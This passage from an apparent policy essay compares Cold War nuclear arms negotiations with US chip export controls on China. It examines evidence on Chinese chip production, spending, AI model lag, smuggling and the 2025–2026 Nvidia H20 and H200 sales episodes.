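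The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption.

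Historians doubt that any other order of steps would have saved the plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway shows from Stalin's cables that Stalin followed the talks closely, but warns that this doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. Stalin had begun his crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and he also wanted to stop the Americans from gaining politically from their monopoly. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Truman refused to give up the American bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union couldn't build one, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The bomb had become more valuable to him because American forces were leaving Europe quickly and Soviet forces were not.

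Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They add that by the middle of 1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. In July, during the talks, it tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

People who write about AI often blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its order of events. One forum post from June 2026, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American commitment to disarm eventually "a pinky promise". The order gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but there is strong evidence that he would have refused anyway. The episode is therefore little help in judging whether a better-designed offer could win over a rival that is still undecided. It is much better evidence that once a rival has begun a crash programme, an offer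 is unlikely to stop it.

### Multiple warheads and SALT I

In 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a study of this failure, *The Baruch Plan*, hoping it would help American negotiators prepare for a second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first round had just ended with an agreement that left out the weapon in which the United States had its clearest lead.

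That weapon was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. MIRVs give an advantage to whichever side shoots first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 of its rival's missiles and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 200, and it still has 800.

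In 1964 the Soviet Union, then far behind, rejected an American proposal to freeze both arsenals. By 1969 the two sides were close to parity in long-range missiles. Gerard Smith, who headed the American arms control agency, proposed that both should "stop where we are", with no additional launchers, no missile defences and no MIRVs.

Smith's proposal was urgent because satellites and radar could detect MIRV flight tests, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had tested MIRVs on its Minuteman missiles seven times by June 1969 and planned another 21 tests in the following year. President Nixon forbade Smith to present the proposal to the Soviets.

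In April 1970, each side made an offer that suited its own stage of development. The Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but not on producing them, with on-site inspections. They had almost finished testing, so they could have stockpiled a weapon that the test ban would have kept the Soviets from developing. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment but not on testing, without inspections. They could then have caught up in testing, and the Americans would have had no way to check Soviet factories.

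Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, concludes that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, designed the American offer so that Moscow would refuse it. They wanted to regain nuclear superiority, but they needed to look willing because the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend new deployments. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, agrees in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), noting that the Americans also asked to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and wanted Moscow to dismantle early-warning radars. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking that it was clever of the Soviets to suggest banning something only the Americans had.

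SALT I, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers for five years but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles to America's 1,054, and 740 on submarines to America's 656. The White House estimated that the United States would still be ahead in warheads, by about 5,900 to 3,700. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for American officials, praised the agreement for stopping some Soviet programmes "while we continue our own".

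The American lead in MIRVs lasted about two more years. The Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Soviet missiles were bigger, so each could carry more warheads. Edward Rowny, an American general who took part in the later talks, noted that the Minuteman III carried three warheads, while the new Soviet missiles carried four, six or ten.

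Kissinger then tried to negotiate the limits he had avoided. In May 1973 he proposed that the Soviets stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs. He admitted privately that the position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev flatly refused. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford provisionally agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, though a complete ban might have been possible five years earlier.

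The following month Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon finds the first statement disingenuous, because Kissinger had warned Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would put American missiles at risk.

Kissinger defended MIRVs as the quickest way to compensate when the Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and the United States had stopped building more. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma* he rejected the charge that SALT had caused America's later problems, and instead blamed the failure to reach a further agreement and the decisions of later administrations.

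Kieninger admits that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze. The American refusal did not start the Soviet programme, since the CIA had noticed the first signs of it by June 1969. But by refusing, the United States gave up a chance to stop that programme while a ban was still easy to check. By 1974, according to a phone call between Kissinger and the defence secretary, the United States had "nothing left to offer the Soviets" in return for restraint.

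### The 1972 treaty on missile defences

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day as SALT I, but the ABM Treaty lasted much longer. The Soviet Union had started building a missile defence around Moscow in the mid-1960s. Nixon answered with Safeguard, a plan for up to 12 American sites. Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969.

Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences, and in 1970 they offered a separate agreement to limit them. Kissinger refused because he would have lost his means of persuading Moscow to restrain its missile force. In a compromise in May 1971, the Americans accepted a separate treaty on defences and the Soviets accepted some limits on offensive missiles alongside it. The treaty allowed each side two sites, one to protect its capital and one a missile field.

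Both countries accepted the same limit at the same time, before either had built a nationwide defence, so Moscow didn't have to rely on a later American concession. Kissinger's scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor even a complete ban without inspectors. Safeguard was also a good bargaining chip because the Soviets took it seriously and the Americans could do without it. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* conceded that Congress would not have approved the full system, so Nixon gave up something he probably couldn't have built.

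Kieninger thinks that using Safeguard, the American missile defence system, as a bargaining chip did avoidable harm. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator asked about banning missile defences altogether. A ban would have removed the main public justification for MIRVs, their ability to overwhelm a defence. Nixon blocked the idea, partly to keep Safeguard. Krepon argued in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that MIRVs drove the arms race so strongly that it continued at full speed even after the treaty ruled out national defences. The bargain therefore limited missile defences and held down the number of Soviet launchers, as the Americans intended, but it didn't restrain MIRVs, which they had kept out of it.

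### Reykjavik and the 1987 treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders worried that the United States could strike first and then use such a shield to stop the missiles they had left to fire back.

Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986 and tried to reassure him. He offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev replied that he was sorry but couldn't take the offer seriously, because the United States wouldn't give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said that for the United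 States to share its most advanced technology would be a second American Revolution, and that it would not happen.

Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he didn't think the president knew what the project contained. He seems to have doubted Reagan's sincerity less than his ability to keep the promise, which is an example of the commitment problem. Reagan also reminded him that the United States had offered to give up its atomic monopoly after the war, when it "could have dictated to the whole world". Reagan saw that offer, the Baruch Plan, as proof of American good faith, but the Soviet government of 1946 had seen it as a way for the United States to keep its monopoly.

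Gorbachev wanted the assurance to come first. He proposed that both countries promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on missile defence to the laboratory while they made deep cuts. He told Reagan that SDI didn't worry him militarily, since the Soviet Union would find a different and cheaper answer. His difficulty was political, because he couldn't explain to his people and allies why they should disarm while the treaty collapsed. The next day the two men discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over the word "laboratory". Reagan wrote in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," as quoted by Christopher Klein in an article for History.com.

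Fourteen months after Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a narrower treaty. The Soviet Union had aimed mobile SS-20 missiles at Western Europe since the late 1970s, and NATO had responded by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles from 1983. At Reykjavik Gorbachev proposed removing both sides' missiles from Europe, and Reagan agreed in principle, provided they also reached a settlement on Soviet missiles in Asia. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on these weapons conditional on limits to SDI. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

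Under the INF Treaty, each side destroyed its banned missiles over the same three years while the other's inspectors watched, and either could have stopped if the other had cheated. Gorbachev therefore didn't have to believe Reagan's promise about SDI to sign it. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but Gorbachev told Reagan at Reykjavik that the Soviets would now want verification "three times more" than the Americans did.

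Supporters of negotiating from strength have good evidence in the 1987 INF Treaty. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when NATO had none to give up, and Moscow refused. It accepted after American missiles were in place. At Reykjavik, the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze called Gorbachev's offer the best Soviet proposal in 25 years. Reagan's refusal to trade away SDI didn't prevent the treaty.

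American strength alone didn't produce the treaty. When the American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led it until March 1985, faced the same missiles and the same SDI programme but never made an offer like Gorbachev's. Records published by the National Security Archive show that Gorbachev told his assistants two weeks before Reykjavik that they had to take American interests into account. The deployments gave Reagan something to trade, but he also needed a Soviet leader who wanted to trade for it. Reagan got the treaty by agreeing to scrap the missiles, but his refusal to limit SDI blocked a much larger bargain in 1986.

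The summit looked like a failure at the time. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Shultz called it a "conceptual breakthrough" ten years later and recalled Gorbachev telling him that it had been a turning point because the two leaders had talked honestly about what mattered. On that view, the offer did some good even though Gorbachev didn't believe it, because it kept the two men talking.

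### Which promises the other side believed

| American offer | Order of steps | How Moscow could check | What the United States kept meanwhile | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Give up the bomb, 1946** | Soviet Union opens up first | A new international authority | Its bombs and the means to make more | Abstained, then blocked it |
| **Ban MIRV tests and deployment, 1970** | Both stop, with American tests nearly finished | Satellites and inspectors | A tested design and the right to produce it | Refused |
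| **Limit missile defences, 1972** | Both at once | Satellites | Two sites, and its MIRVs | Signed |
| **Share missile defences, 1986** | Both disarm while the United States develops the shield | No way to check in advance | SDI | Disbelieved it |
| **Scrap intermediate-range missiles, 1987** | Both at once, over three years | Inspectors on the ground | No missiles of this kind after three years | Signed |

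The five offers can't show which condition mattered most, because the two that succeeded met nearly all of them. Both involved simultaneous steps, workable checks and an American programme that Washington was prepared to give up or limit. Inspection wasn't enough by itself, since the failed offers of 1946 and 1970 both included it. In 1970 the Americans even asked for it to give Moscow a reason to refuse. Checks seem to have helped when they covered steps both sides were taking, and when the side asking for them wanted an agreement.

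Cold War arms agreements depended on rough parity, which is a problem for anyone who wants to gain a lead before negotiating. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze when it was far behind and negotiated seriously once it had nearly caught up. Parity didn't have to be exact. The United States was well ahead in warheads at the time of the 1972 agreement, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the 1987 treaty. Both times, each country could destroy the other whatever happened, so neither country's survival depended on the remaining differences.

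AI may not offer such a resting point. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful. They also expect AI to be harder to verify. A Chinese government that was six months behind might therefore refuse a freeze for the same reason the Soviets rejected one in 1964, and an American government might refuse it for fear of losing its six-month lead.

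If Washington treated some of its chip controls as Nixon treated Safeguard, the missile defense system he agreed to limit in exchange for Soviet limits, it could offer to relax them in step with Chinese limits that inspectors could confirm. Amodei's proposal to keep export controls while seeking coordination is closer to Reagan's refusal to trade away SDI. Washington and Moscow still reached a useful agreement in 1987, but it had to cover other weapons that both sides could give up. Gorbachev also doubted Reagan's promise to share SDI because the United States would not share even equipment for milk factories. China could similarly doubt a promise to share AI's benefits later while the United States withholds advanced chips.

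## What chip controls have done to China's chips, spending and AI models

China spends more on chips than it did before October 2022, its factories make more of them, and its best AI models have stayed roughly half a year behind American ones. Countries and firms outside the controls offer a good comparison for some of the spending and for the firms Washington has blacklisted, but almost none for AI models.

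### Spending

China began funding self-reliance in chips well before the controls. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials within ten years. American pressure then made the effort more urgent. In April 2018 Washington barred American firms from supplying the telecoms company ZTE, which nearly collapsed, and in May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List.

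China's government has raised a national chip fund every five years, and the funds' sizes are a rough measure of its effort. The first had about 139 billion yuan, the second (2019) 204 billion and the third (2024) 344 billion, or about $47 billion. If the third had grown by 47 per cent, as the second did, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, so faster growth after 2022 added some 44 billion, or $6 billion. That is a small increase, and two funds are too few to establish a trend, especially as American restrictions on ZTE and Huawei may already have enlarged the second. Governments that faced no American controls were also subsidising chips by then, including America's own, whose CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside about $52 billion for chipmaking and research.

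Purchases of chipmaking machines are better evidence, because they can be compared with purchases in the rest of the world. By the equipment industry's count, China bought about $28 billion of machines in 2022 and $50 billion in 2024. Purchases everywhere else fell over the same period, from about $79 billion to $68 billion. The controls are the obvious explanation for the difference, but part of China's increase was stockpiling before Dutch and Japanese restrictions took effect, and many of the machines went into factories for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly don't cover.

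Chinese AI companies also want to spend more, but mainly on American products. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, up from about 85 billion in 2025, according to a newspaper report cited in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules permit, worth over $35 billion at list price, as CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports.

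American companies have raised their spending faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, calculates that the five largest American cloud companies increased their share of the AI compute it could trace from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Everyone else's combined share, including China's, fell. ByteDance's larger budget could therefore be a result of the worldwide boom in AI, and these figures do not link it to the controls.

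### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) to make them. SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. It gets similar results from older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI processors worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier.

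In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's target for 2026 is 750,000 chips, and it expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, made the silicon dies for some of the earlier Ascends. Analysts estimate that Huawei obtained more than two million of these dies through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the orders in 2024. Output figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make.

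Estimates of the chips' performance differ. Epoch AI puts Huawei's new Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Tom's Hardware places one version of it between the H100 and the stronger H200. The estimates probably differ partly because of the number formats used in the comparison, since the Ascend can calculate with four-bit numbers and those Nvidia chips can't. DeepSeek's researchers, who have good reason to want an accurate answer, found that the older Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring 384 of them together. The resulting system uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, but China has enough electricity to run it.

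Quantity is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year. Huawei would have to double its output almost five times to reach Nvidia's present level. Its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

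Huawei's biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's two big memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, are having a record year, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026), and YMTC is doing so while on the Entity List. But memory prices have soared everywhere, and no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Since Washington restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese firms have bought foreign supplies on the grey market, according to a Reuters source quoted in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

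The chip shortage has raised costs for Chinese AI developers. CNews reports that Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent in two months in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 950DT now lists at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), while Nvidia was offering the H200 to Chinese customers for about $27,000 at the start of the year. CNA reports that the H200 has capabilities Chinese chips still can't match. The worldwide shortage of HBM, rather than the controls, explains part of the increase.

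Chinese equipment makers are growing quickly. According to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*, companies building chip factories must now show that at least half their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, with a long-term goal of 100 per cent. Naura, the largest of these suppliers, increased its revenue by 30 per cent in the first half of 2025. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

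Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from a company that hosts open AI models, says that American controls "correlate" with faster Chinese chip production. The link is very likely causal, since Huawei sells to companies that would rather have Nvidia's chips. But the controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold production back. China probably makes more AI chips than it would with Nvidia in the market, but fewer than it would with free access to EUV machines and HBM.

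### Firms on the Entity List and firms off it

Economists have looked for firmer evidence by comparing Chinese firms that the US blacklisted with similar firms that it did not. If the two groups were growing at similar rates before the listing and diverged afterward, the listing is the likely cause.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tracked the links between suppliers and customers in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After a listing, the Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, though this count doesn't show whether the new suppliers were as good as the old. Their existing suppliers in third countries, especially American allies, also sold more. The American suppliers lost 2.5 per cent of their market value on average, about $130 billion in total, and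 didn't find new customers to replace the ones they lost in the following three years. The paper also found no significant fall in the American firms' capital spending, which weakens the argument that losing Chinese sales makes them invest less.

The studies of research and patents are harder to reconcile. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. Officials had proposed restricting 77 categories of product but exempted 18, so the study could compare Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only exempted ones. Other studies examine the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, matches listed firms with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa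 and Yang, 2025) matches firms to study their research budgets. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also compare listed and unlisted firms before and after the listing.

| Study | Restriction | Effect on the Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
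| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Patents down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity List | Research intensity up 17% in the next year, little or negative effect on innovation |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List, 2017–2022 | Research spending and patent applications both up |

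The 2007 rule produced the largest response, which extended beyond importers. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those fields. But American officials left some products unrestricted partly because other countries also sold them, so importers of restricted and unrestricted products may have differed from the start. The data end in 2013, and probably few of the goods were as hard to replace as an EUV machine.

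Research intensity can also rise when a firm spends less on research, because it usually means research spending divided by revenue. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that a listing cut a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent, but didn't make the firm noticeably more likely to fail. If a firm lost 58 per cent of its revenue and halved its research budget, its research intensity would rise by 19 per cent. The study comes from MITRE, a non-profit that works mainly for the American government, and it can't distinguish a firm that shrank from one that moved its business into a new company under another name.

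Cao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement over patents. The decline they found came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors, while firms without such partners filed more patents than before. Losing these collaborators seems to have hurt firms more than losing access to American parts. Firms in fields that supply the blacklisted firms also filed slightly more patents, which fits the 2007 result.

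None of these studies measures the effects of the October 2022 chip rules. The Entity List restricts particular firms, which can be compared with unlisted ones, but the chip rules apply to the whole country and leave no unaffected Chinese AI laboratories for comparison. The studies do show that listed firms find substitutes quickly and often get more state help. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* names subsidies as one reason for the higher research intensity. It is much less certain whether the extra effort produces better technology.

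### Why the lag in AI models is hard to interpret

The lag of six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports is close to the earlier average. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese models have improved quickly, but so have American ones, and the lag gives no sign that Chinese models have improved faster.

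Some researchers think scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the first American limits. The company put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites Tencent's use of H20 chips to run its Hunyuan-Large model as evidence that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

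American laboratories had far more chips and also cut their costs quickly. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, guessed in early 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and argued that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on that trend. If so, a shortage of chips may have affected which techniques DeepSeek chose without making it more efficient than its rivals.

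Amodei's figure also helps explain how China stays close with so little compute. If the compute needed falls fourfold in a year, a laboratory that matches an American model six and a half months later needs only about half as much compute as the American model did. China has about a sixteenth of America's total, but a single large training run takes only a small part of a country's compute. The rest goes on experiments and serving users. A shortage should therefore limit how many ideas a laboratory can test and how many customers it can serve more than it limits how good its best model can be.

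Smuggling makes the effect of the controls harder to see. Epoch AI thinks tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024, while CNAS's central estimate for that year is 140,000. Both numbers are small compared with the million chips Nvidia sold legally, although the smuggled chips were better. DeepSeek has reportedly used smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World*. Nvidia denies knowing about the secret data centres said to house them.

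Rented compute could matter much more, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese firms use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures a chip's peak speed relative to an H100's. Suppliers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, so Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from about 3 to 45 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute. At the high end, the ban on selling them chips would make little difference to what they can train.

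Copying has a similar effect. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But if ChinaTalk's estimate is right, distillation and other ways of closely following American developers save China about seven months, more than any plausible amount of smuggling would.

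A lag of six months could therefore mean that the controls hurt and copying made up the difference, or that smugglers and cloud companies had already weakened the controls. Measuring the lag more precisely wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### What happened when Nvidia could sell again

The American decisions to let Nvidia sell H20 and H200 chips to China partly test whether the bans drove Beijing towards Chinese chips. If the bans did, lifting them might have eased the pressure on Chinese companies to buy at home.

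That pressure increased with the H20, which Washington allowed to be sold to China again in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials found this insulting and discouraged companies from buying. *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (TradingPedia, 2026), which relays Reuters, reports that Beijing had effectively stopped the sales by about August. Beijing had other reasons, including a stated worry about hidden tracking features in the chips, but this is still the best recent example of a US official's statement undoing a US concession.

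Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way, although it is roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

- January 2026: Chinese customs officers tell shipping agents that the H200 can't enter the country. Officials tell technology companies to buy it only when "necessary", and The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gives university research as an example. Companies have by then ordered more than two million, nearly three times Nvidia's stock.
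- July: officials tell Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they may get permission to buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. For inference, which means running finished models, Beijing wants them to put Chinese chips first.
- Early November: several large internet companies have received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 wait in Hong Kong for Chinese approval.
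- 17 November: Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and says it has stopped shipping.

At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 H200s. The true number is probably lower, because the $2.4 billion also covers other chips of the same generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so most of them can't have come from that quarter's sales.

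AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no reason for halting H200 sales to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before the halt, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington had issued new export rules the day before it. The final halt is therefore poor evidence about Beijing's policy, though Beijing's restrictions had already kept most of the chips out.

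Critics of the controls can argue that three years of bans convinced Beijing it couldn't rely on American chips, and that one friendlier decision wasn't enough to change its mind. The earlier record supports them. Before October 2022, Beijing let its companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely, even though it had launched Made in China 2025 seven years earlier.

Defenders of the controls can reply that Beijing had little to protect in 2022, but by 2025 Huawei had a product that large imports of H200s could have pushed out of the market. On this view, China would eventually have shut Nvidia out anyway, and the American ban only sped that up. This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of the bans, which helped create the Huawei business that Beijing now protects. Reuters' sources also thought Beijing might be using the restrictions as leverage in trade talks.

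Either way, the episode weakens the case for selling chips to China. According to The Daily Upside, the White House hoped that access to Nvidia's chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slow Huawei down. Huang, whose company stood to earn billions, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". But Chinese companies can't depend on chips that Beijing won't let in, and with 600,000 of them sitting in a warehouse, Washington can't expect much in return for offering them in a negotiation.

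Beijing relaxed its limits somewhat once companies needed chips for training, and the companies had wanted them throughout. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, CNA reports. In the contest model's example, a rise of that size doubled the cost of competing. Both governments caused the actual increase, and Beijing's restrictions were tighter for most of 2026.

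### China without the controls

Some of the best evidence for defenders of the controls comes from Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his team used most of its compute just to meet customers' demand. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the gaps in the model's general knowledge to a smaller amount of training compute.

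These men would all benefit if Washington relaxed the controls, which is a reason to discount what they say. But a Chinese executive who admits that the ban hurts also contradicts his government's message that China can manage alone, and gives Washington a reason to keep the ban. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, whose company gains customers from the ban, stayed closer to the government's message in June 2025, when he told the *People's Daily* that there was no need to worry about chips.

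The order for two million H200s gives a rough idea of how much compute the controls have kept from China. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, and an Ascend 950 about half, by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei's target of 750,000 chips would therefore equal about 375,000 H100s, less than a fifth of what Chinese companies tried to buy from Nvidia. Those companies may have ordered more than they needed because they expected rationing. Nvidia couldn't have filled the whole order, and American rules capped sales to China at half of what Nvidia sold to customers in the United States. Even so, China would have far more compute now if it had been free to buy from Nvidia since 2022. The Daily Upside quotes two opponents of the H200 sales, the former White House official Rush Doshi and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, who fear that Chinese companies would use the extra compute to compete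 with American ones around the world.

Critics put more weight on what Huawei and its suppliers gain. CEPA, a Washington think tank, takes the New York Fed paper and research on the 2007 rule to mean that the controls are helping Chinese companies and hurting American ones. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break with China in semiconductors. Long's institute, ITIF, takes money from technology companies and wants fewer controls. But in her model Chinese firms gain only $9 billion of those sales, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain $62 billion.

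That result supports the reply in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, which accepts that the controls cost American firms money but argues that the real danger comes from foreign competitors who take the lost sales. The reply proposes bringing allies into the controls. Chinese buyers would then have fewer foreign alternatives, and more of the business would go to Huawei and Naura.

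## What Chinese leaders and laboratories say and do about the race

American controls would push China into a race for superintelligence only if Chinese leaders saw the controls as a threat and responded by pursuing more powerful AI. They could also respond by making their own chips, spreading the AI they already have through the economy, or withholding exports that Americans need. Chinese speeches and plans give some evidence of which responses they have chosen, and China's purchases and investments give more.

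### How Beijing describes the controls

In March 2023, five months after the first broad chip rules, Xi Jinping, who had usually avoided criticising the United States by name, accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Officials have since used the same language about the chip controls themselves. In October 2025 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, said Washington had repeatedly imposed chip controls since 2022 and had coerced other countries into "suppressing and containing China", according to Sinocism's *US “seriously distorts and exaggerates China’s measures”?*. She objected to American rules that cover foreign-made products if they contain any controlled American part or were made with American technology. She also complained that the United States had announced 20 measures against China in the three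 weeks or so after trade talks in Madrid.

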